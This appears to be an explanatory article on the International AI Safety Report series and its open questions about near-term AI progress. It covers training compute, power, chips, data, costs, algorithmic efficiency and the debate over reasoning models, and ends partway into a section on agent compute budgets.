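# Open questions on near-term AI progress in the International AI Safety Report 2025

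## What did the 2025 report say about the future of AI capabilities, and what did it leave open?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to manage it. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the attending countries, the EU and the UN agreed to support a shared scientific account of the subject. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

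Ninety-six experts contributed to the full edition. Some of them sat on an advisory panel, for which the UN, the EU, 30 countries and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had nominated the members. The independent writers had full discretion over the content, but the report recommends no policies and largely leaves aside the benefits of AI. It also leaves out how regulation might change the speed of development, although Bengio and the other writers concede that this speed "is not a purely technical question". The outlook on future capabilities, which fills the fifteen pages of Section 1.3, is therefore mostly about technology and resources.

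### The basic terms

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. GPT-4, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, qualifies because it can write programs, translate and summarise documents, unlike a program that only plays chess. Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict text, such as continuing "the capital of France is" with "Paris". Post-training then strengthens particular abilities, for example by rewarding the model for solving mathematics problems correctly. Training compute is the total number of calculations used across these stages, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). In the second full edition of the series, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations.

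Scaling means using more compute and data to get a more capable model. GPT-1 could rarely produce a coherent paragraph, but its much larger successors can hold long conversations. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and its size, data and compute. In a 2022 experiment that Bengio reproduces, Hoffmann and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that their error at predicting the next word fell predictably as compute rose. A training method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach the same performance. The compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance at classifying images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

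Compute also matters after training. Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on an answer. For example, a model that adds two long numbers step by step uses more than one that gives the total at once. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI's o1 was the leading example when the 2025 edition went to press. An AI agent plans and acts over many steps, using software tools, with little human oversight. To fix a bug, for example, it might open the program's files, change the code and run the tests. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems such as the mathematics test MATH.

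### The argument of Section 1.3

The main finding of the International AI Safety Report 2025 on future capabilities was that general-purpose AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years, and that both expert opinion and the available evidence supported each of these trajectories. The report did not define the three speeds in numbers, give their probabilities or count how many experts favoured each, so the finding rules out very little as a forecast. The practical point was that policymakers would have to prepare for all three.

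The International AI Safety Report 2025 starts with recent progress, which was rapid. On MATH, a test whose problems range from primary-school to competition level, systems scored around 5% when it appeared in 2021. Three years later, o1 scored 94.8%, matching an expert human tester who had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Generating a million words with GPT-3 cost a user about $25 in 2022, but by 2023 it cost almost $1 with Llama 2 7B, which performed equally well. Developers were also working on agents and on having several copies of a model work together. The report calls it "often unclear" how much of this carries over to practical work.

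Experts disagreed most about whether scaling, refining and combining existing methods can remove the limits of current systems. Some of those limits seem strange to humans. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" may fail to say who the ninth Chancellor was. Researchers who expect scaling to fix such failures point out that scaling laws have held across million-fold and even billion-fold increases in training compute, and that many weaknesses of early language models disappeared as the models grew. Sceptics reply that the models rely at least partly on memorised patterns and lack common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. On this view, progress needs new concepts, and nobody can predict when those will arrive.

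The International AI Safety Report 2025 does not take a side in this dispute, and its evidence is mixed. Some models had trained on the solutions to benchmarks later used to test them, so their high scores show little about their abilities. Others did well on mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data. The same model can also both memorise and reason, so evidence of one does not rule out the other. Scaling laws cannot settle the dispute either. They are observed patterns that are not guaranteed to hold beyond the range researchers have measured. They also describe average performance, so a lower error at predicting words does not show which abilities will appear, or when. However, nobody had established that the main scaling laws were breaking down, despite news reports that they were.

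Training compute for leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 judged that this could probably continue until around 2030 if companies kept investing. The report examined electricity, chips, data and the difficulty of coordinating very large numbers of chips, and considered it more likely than not that the pace would become unsustainable after the 2020s. It left open whether the resulting models would repay the expense.

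Better algorithms could add to the gains from larger resources. Training methods had been improving steadily, but large conceptual breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict from past trends. Even a breakthrough might take years to produce benefits, because some innovations show their full effect only at large scale, where experiments are expensive, and new methods have to work on existing hardware.

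AI had also begun to help with AI research by writing code, selecting training data and aiding chip design. Bengio reports an experiment by Wijk and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents outperformed expert engineers on open-ended AI research tasks when both had two hours or less, but the engineers did better with eight hours or more. How much such help would speed up the field had "received little study". This question matters a great deal for the extremely rapid trajectory, because AI that improves AI research could bring the next improvement sooner.

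Section 1.3 closes with problems for policymakers, most of which stem from poor measurement. Benchmarks do not always represent real-world capabilities. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency rest on little data, which is a problem for policies that monitor training compute. If methods improve quickly, a developer can reach a worrying ability with far less compute than the policy assumes. Governments thus face what the report calls the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

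Put as questions, the uncertainties behind the three trajectories are these:

- Can developers keep multiplying training compute until 2030 and beyond, and will the returns justify the cost?
- Will human-written text run short, and can images, video or machine-generated data make up for it?
- Will scaling laws hold at sizes nobody has yet tried?
- Can anyone predict when a particular ability will appear?
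- Do high benchmark scores reflect reasoning that carries over to real work?
- Can existing methods make AI reliable on long tasks, or does that need a breakthrough?
- How far will inference-time compute help, especially where nobody can quickly check an answer?
- How much will AI speed up AI research?

### The same split in May 2024

Experts were already divided when the interim report came out. The report, which had 75 contributors, considered the same three speeds of progress as the 2025 report but was more explicit about what experts believed. Some thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The interim report traced the disagreement to whether scaling up and refining existing techniques would bring rapid progress, or whether that approach was fundamentally limited and progress depended on unpredictable breakthroughs. It also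 noted that the two views need not contradict each other, since a model can reason worse than most people and still be better than the model before it.

The full report of January 2025 kept the interim report's conclusion that progress in AI capabilities could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, although the evidence had changed in the eight months between them. The interim report described step-by-step reasoning as something many researchers were exploring, while the full report described it as an additional form of scaling that had already produced results. The interim report said that general-purpose AI "might be deployed" to accelerate AI research, and the full report said it was being "increasingly deployed". The full report also extended the compute projections from the end of 2026 to 2030. Keeping such a wide range despite the new evidence made the conclusion unlikely to be wrong, but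 it gives readers little help in judging which rate of progress to expect.

The interim report also drew on a narrower range of contributors. Bengio had kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, though he acknowledged that they were the main driver of recent advances. Industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, commented on the full edition. One panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, recorded his view that the interim report's tone was too negative. He objected more to its general outlook than to its account of capabilities.

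### The Chair's note and o3

Writing of the full edition ended on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, the successor to o1. The main text was left unchanged, but Bengio added a Chair's note before it, and footnotes in the summary and Section 1.3 refer to the note. The note charts benchmark scores from June 2023 to December 2024, and o3 scores well above earlier models. The table gives OpenAI's announced scores for the tests in the chart, as listed in Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. The earlier ARC-AGI result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

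| Test | What it measures | Earlier result | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 2% (existing models) | 25.2% |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract reasoning with visual puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o) | 75.7%; 87.5% with high compute |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for elite students | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real-world software engineering | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% |

OpenAI also showed a result on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. According to the programmer Simon Willison's live notes on the presentation, o3 scored 87.7%, while o1 had scored 78.0%, slightly below its preview version.

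The ARC-AGI score surprised people most. Models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% on that test, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need to be updated. Bengio said he was among the many experts who until recently had thought such a result out of reach. He concluded in the note that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate", and that inference-time compute might overcome earlier limitations. Inference-time compute makes models more expensive to use, but he took R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that the cost could come down. He also thought it urgent to understand how developers' own use of AI affects the speed of AI development.

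The o3 scores were real evidence against the slow trajectory, but weaker evidence than they appeared. They came from o3's developer before the public could use the model, and there was no public information about how it handled open-ended work. Under the chart, Bengio notes that some recent models had benefited from better supporting software and more computation at test time. The rise in scores therefore reflects more computation per question as well as better models. On ARC-AGI, the high-compute version of o3 used 172 times as much compute as the low-compute version and scored about twelve percentage points higher.

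### Later instalments

In the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that AI was advancing too quickly for a single yearly report. The chair and lead writers made the same case in an article for the news site Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, recalling that in January reasoning models had been a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, Bengio and colleagues attributed many of the year's biggest gains to post-training and inference-time compute. They also reported progress in the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. For software and reasoning tasks at 50% success, the best result rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year.

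The next instalment, the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management and did not address the outlook for capabilities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Second key update*, 2025) gives its date as 25 November.

The second full edition, with more than 100 experts taking part, came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). According to the abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries nominated panel members, one fewer than before. The United States, which had a panel member in 2025, is not on the new list. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They also renamed the forecasting section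 "Capabilities by 2030" and built it around four scenarios developed with the OECD.

As of early December 2026, that edition is still the latest in the series. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa also co-chair a separate UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. That report has a wider scope. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, from the trajectory of AI science to human rights, culture and child safety.

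## Can developers keep increasing the compute, data and money that go into training?

Developers have increased training compute at roughly the rate that the 2025 report projected, and they have arranged for enough chips, power and credit to continue for another year or two. After that, growth will probably slow, because the leading companies cannot keep increasing their compute faster than the world increases its production of AI chips. Researchers know less about the supply of data and how fast training methods improve.

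### Growth rates

The table compares yearly growth rates in the two full reports with those in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. Both reports take many of their figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. A dash means the source gives no comparable yearly rate.

| Input | 2025 report | 2026 report | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 5x | 5x |
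| Training data | 2.5x | 2.5x | – |
| Energy for training | 3x | – | – |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2x to 6x | – |
| Hardware efficiency (computation per dollar) | 1.3x | – | 1.49x |
| Cost of training | – | – | 3.5x |

The change from 4x to 5x does not mean that growth sped up. The 2025 figure covers notable machine learning models since 2010, while Epoch AI's covers only the leading language models since 2020. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x also includes the older figure. The newer rates are consistent with each other. If compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5x in the table.

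Some of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that run length has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, give or take two years. Beyond that length, developers would do better to start again with newer methods and chips. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

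### The projections for 2026 and 2030

In the 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues projected models with 100 times GPT-4's training compute by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030. These projections follow from the trend of fourfold growth a year, at which compute grows 100 times in 3.3 years and 10,000 times in 6.6. Counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, compute would reach those levels in mid-2026 and late 2029.

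The 2026 report contains two projections that differ by a factor of about 24. The key findings give 125-fold growth by 2030, but the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold growth if the trend continues. At 5x a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,125-fold takes five. Since the report came out in February 2026, five years is closer to the right span. For 125-fold growth over five years, the rate would have to fall to about 2.6x a year. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the 3,000-fold figure may extend the trend, while the 125-fold figure may be a forecast that allows for a slowdown.

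The projection for 2026 is almost due. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a model with 100 times as much training compute would need 2 × 10^27. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary from about spring 2026 is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, almost exactly when a model of that size would be expected if training compute grew fourfold each year.

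Larger models have probably followed. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training compute of a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 65 times that of GPT-4. This is an outsider's guess, and even careful estimates for closed models are rough. For example, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The 100-fold projection therefore looks slightly high or about right, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

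The hardware for such a run exists. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month, and expected that figure to more than double by the end of 2026. A site that can do 40 such runs a month could do one run 100 times the size of GPT-4's in two and a half months. In May, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that Grok 5 was in training at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

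However, developers do not always use their capacity this way. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 broke that pattern. Companies also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for running its products. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A smaller training run than expected may therefore reflect a choice about where compute is most useful.

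### Estimated ceilings for 2030

Both reports rely on one study for their claim that growth can continue until about 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four physical constraints would allow. It assumes that one company could get only 10% to 40% of the available chips and power, and that a run would last two to nine months. The last column divides these estimates by the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4.

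| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, sites across the US | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
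| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, and a token is a word or part of a word. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 floating-point operations (FLOP), 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. They expected electricity to run short first, then chips.

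We can compare the 2026 report's two projections with these ceilings. Growth of 125-fold from Grok 4's training compute gives about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, well within what the study considered feasible. Growth of 3,000-fold gives 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, more than seven times the study's main estimate.

### Power

The 2025 report estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW of power. The 2026 report raised this to 4 to 16 GW. For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW.

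Sevilla and colleagues based their estimate of the power needed for a 2030 training run on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 MW. The projected 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. Small changes in these assumptions would change the estimate by several gigawatts.

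In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that US construction plans could probably support a training run of about 10 GW, which covers the lower part of their range but not the top. Such a run would use about twice as much power as all US AI capacity, which Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* had estimated at around 5 GW.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The record is growing by about 3.3x a year, slower than the 5x a year for training compute. If both trends continue, developers will use up the spare capacity at single sites and have to spread their largest training runs over several.

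Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The measures restrict construction only in particular places, so developers can look elsewhere, but finding a new site with a large grid connection takes time. Since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, projects that voters blocked in 2026 would mostly have added capacity in 2028 or later.

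### Chips and memory

A chip factory takes three to five years to build, but the 2025 report argued that a leading company could keep increasing its compute by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI did this in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold that year, while the world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold. At the end of the year, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

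Growth from taking a larger share of the world's AI compute will run out. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of that compute and quadruple their amount every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. Production is still rising quickly, but Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

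Sevilla and colleagues identified two main constraints on chip supply: advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Memory became scarce in 2026. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026.

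So far the shortage has hurt phone and computer makers more than AI developers, who can pay more. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Google-designed AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But AI developers face higher prices too. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

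### Delays between chips

Training speed is limited even with unlimited chips. A model processes each batch of data through its layers in order, then works backwards through them to adjust itself, and the chips must exchange results along the way. Developers can use larger batches to make better use of the chips, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less from the extra data. Larger models also need more batches, which must be processed one after another. A large enough run cannot finish in a reasonable time, however many chips it has.

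Sevilla and colleagues put this limit at 3 × 10^30 FLOP or more, 15 times their main estimate for 2030. If training compute grew 5x a year, developers would close that gap in less than two years. The 2025 report gave a wider range, with some estimates as low as 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, which would make the limit a problem by 2030. New ways of connecting chips could raise the limit.

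### Data

Language models in 2017 trained on a few billion words, and leading models in 2023 trained on several trillion. The 2025 report projected that, at this pace, developers could exhaust human-written text on the internet by 2030.

How soon that happens depends on what counts as usable text. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words. The 2026 report put high-quality public text at only about 10 trillion tokens and noted that some training sets were already approaching that size. In the standard approach, developers increase model size and data together, so the amount of data grows with the square root of compute. A run with 10,000 times the compute would therefore need roughly 100 times the data. If the original model was trained on several trillion words, the larger run would need several hundred trillion, about as much as the whole indexed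 web.

Developers can train on the same text more than once, though each repetition helps less. Nesov expects a 2028 model to have less than a quarter of the unique data it would ideally use, and a 2031 model about a fifteenth. Another forum analysis, *Slowdown After 2028*, also predicts that natural text will run out around when compute growth slows. Both are estimates, since companies rarely disclose what they train on.

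Images, audio and video offer much more training material. Sevilla and colleagues thought these sources could triple the usable supply. The 2026 report estimates that video alone could provide 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, at least 100 times the stock of high-quality text. However, a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and researchers do not know how much training on video improves a model's language ability.

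Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, works best where a computer can check the answer. Developers can have a model attempt a programming problem many times, test each program and train the model only on those that pass. The tests add information the model lacked about which attempts were right. OpenAI's o1 learned to reason largely this way, from its own written-out steps.

If synthetic data isn't checked, the model may train on its own mistakes, and errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. Researchers call this model collapse. Checking can be slow in some fields. In medical research, for example, checking an answer may take an experiment lasting months or years. Developers can reduce the build-up of errors by mixing in human-written data or filtering the output for quality. They are also trying to train separate models as checkers, but the 2026 report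 described this as largely theoretical. Synthetic data is therefore likely to help most in mathematics and programming, and it does less to solve the shortage of text on other subjects.

### Money

According to the 2026 report, the compute for a leading training run cost about $500 million, and the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If costs rise 3.5x a year from $500 million, a single run will cost about $75 billion after four years.

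Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the capital spending of the large cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, some of it for leases and power contracts that will pay off later. Epoch AI's broader estimate of AI capital spending is nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the organization projected in June that spending by five large cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

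In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues called this investment a bet on uncertain returns. Revenue has since grown faster than most people would have guessed. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Costs have risen too. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter at almost $10 billion, and OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

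Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's borrowing suggests that finance will not be the next constraint. Investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centres, much of it before the jump in revenue. A separate company borrows the money for the chips, buys them and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the debt. Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the part without a guarantee pays 8.5%.

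This is good evidence that lenders are willing to provide money, but it comes from a company with exceptional growth, and most of the money depended on a guarantee from a supplier that profits from the sale. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales and have to pay Anthropic's debts at the same time.

The longer-term problem is the amount of spending required. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, increasing training compute fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. A slowdown would not stop progress, because developers would still add new chips every year even if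 spending stayed flat.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a newer method needs to match an older model. They can rarely retrain old models, so they estimate this statistically. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared language models released since 2012 and separated the effect of larger models and more data from that of better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year, which the 2025 report rounds to 3x.

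The 2026 report's range of 2x to 6x corresponds to halving times between 12 months and less than five. The range is wide because the data are sparse and the result depends on how much of the improvement researchers credit to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows this dependence with a model in which a capability score rises by *k* each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and by a further *b* each year from better methods. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(*b*/*k*). If compute matters less (a lower *k*), better methods must explain more of the progress.

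To estimate *k*, the study compares models of different sizes within one family. Meta's LLaMA models give a *k* of 0.18 and a *b* of 0.30, for a gain of about 5x a year. LLaMA 2 gives 0.20 and 0.26, for a gain of about 4x. The 95% intervals are much wider than the difference between these estimates, at 2x to 10x and 1x to 10x, where 1x means no improvement. A second measure, which tracks the quality of the methods instead of the most capable models, gives 8x and 4x.

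These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against this. It attributes most past efficiency gains to two changes that help large models much more than small ones. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and data, which developers adopted after the 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues. Together they account for 88% of the estimated gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figure relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments, so the exact share is uncertain.

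If this is right, it is misleading to multiply 5x more compute by 3x better methods and conclude that AI training becomes 15 times more effective each year, because part of the 3x exists only because compute grew. Companies with the most compute would benefit most from new methods, and small developers would catch up more slowly than the average rate implies, which matters for rules based on training compute. Better methods would also be a poor substitute for compute if chips, power or money ran short, since slower growth in compute would slow the gains in efficiency.

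## Will more compute make AI reliable at reasoning and long tasks?

More compute has made AI much better at problems whose answers a computer can check, including software tasks that take people many hours. It has helped less with work that depends on judgement, and the best models still fall short of what one research institute expects from its own staff. Developers now use more of their compute to have models practise on problems and work through answers, and less of the progress comes from making models larger.

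### What scaling laws predict

The best-known scaling law comes from the 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

*loss* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be fully predicted.

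Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so 100 times the compute is enough to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data. The parameter term then shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is *E*. With 100 times the compute, the part of the loss that training can remove would halve, but the total would fall by only 6%, to about 1.81.

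The constants are uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in 2024 and estimated an exponent of about 0.37 for data, which would make extra data more useful.

Because loss is an average over all kinds of text, a model can lower it by learning more names or by following an argument better. Abilities can also appear suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, this rises to 60%, and at 99% to 90%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. A forecaster would still have to know how many steps a task has and how reliable each step will become.

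Training compute also does not reliably predict which model is more capable. According to the 2026 report, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, despite its smaller training run.

### The dispute over current methods

The 2025 report cites a 2024 article in *Science* for the view that scaling and refining current methods could produce AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The article's writers, who include Bengio himself, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, base this view mainly on the long record of gains from scale.

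The sceptics cited in the report have different objections. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that language models lack common sense and people's ability to form abstract concepts. When she, Palmarini and Moskvichev gave GPT-4 simple visual puzzles, it scored far below people. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI needs to learn how the physical world works. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on causal reasoning, and the writer Dana Mackenzie make the more basic argument that data about what happens together cannot by itself show what causes what. For example, a model could learn from data that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but that data would not show whether closing the umbrellas would dry the streets.

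Pearl's argument applies best to a system that only observes. But the text that models learn from includes reports of experiments, and an agent can run its own by changing a program and seeing what happens. The memorisation objection is easier to test. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school mathematics problems, or added irrelevant details, and found that models did worse. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,000 new problems in the style of a popular benchmark, and the leading models did nearly as well on them as on the old ones. In 2024, models had learned methods that worked on new problems, but small changes to a problem could still cause them to make mistakes.

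### Using compute to work on an answer

A model can use more compute after training by writing a longer chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer. This lets it split a problem into parts, find mistakes and try another approach. It can also attempt the problem repeatedly. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 20 has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts.

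Someone or something then has to pick the correct attempt. In programming, tests can do this. Without a way to check answers, the system can choose the most common one, but in this example the correct answer appears only 5% of the time, and a wrong answer may appear more often. Extra attempts therefore help most when answers are easy to check.

Reinforcement learning makes each attempt better. Developers have the model try many problems with known answers and adjust it so that the steps that led to correct answers become more likely. The First Key Update describes gains that came more from this training and inference-time compute than from larger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from more than 100 fields, the best score rose from under 5% for models released in early 2024 to about 26% by August 2025. Pre-training still mattered, since the four largest training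 runs up to then all produced models released in 2025.

Some of this speed may be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it many times over without needing much more compute overall. Once it uses a large share of their total compute, it can grow only as fast as that total.

Inference-time compute has roughly logarithmic returns, so each tenfold increase adds a similar amount to the score. If going from one million to ten million tokens adds ten percentage points, adding another ten requires going to 100 million. The high-compute result for o3 on ARC-AGI was an early example of how much compute such gains can require.

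### Do reasoning models fail above a certain complexity?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, questioned the progress of reasoning models. It tested models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both failed almost completely once the puzzles passed a certain level of difficulty. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the correct method did not help much. The International AI Safety Report presents the finding as a sign that these models may depend on sophisticated pattern-matching. It also cites scores that fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased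 the questions.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test did not separate reasoning from writing out long lists. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a program to print the moves, they could write one.

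The reply explains only some of the failures. The models were already failing at about ten discs, where the 1,023 moves would have fit within their output limit. But small errors would also produce a sudden collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves in only 36% of attempts, and at 99% it would almost never succeed. The Apple results are therefore good evidence that 2025 models were unreliable over long sequences, but weaker evidence that they could not reason. Agents can reduce the problem by writing programs and checking their work as they go.

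### Larger budgets for agents

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much agents gain from extra compute. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the number of tokens each agent could use and tracked how the agent's success rate changed, rather than scoring it at one fixed token budget.
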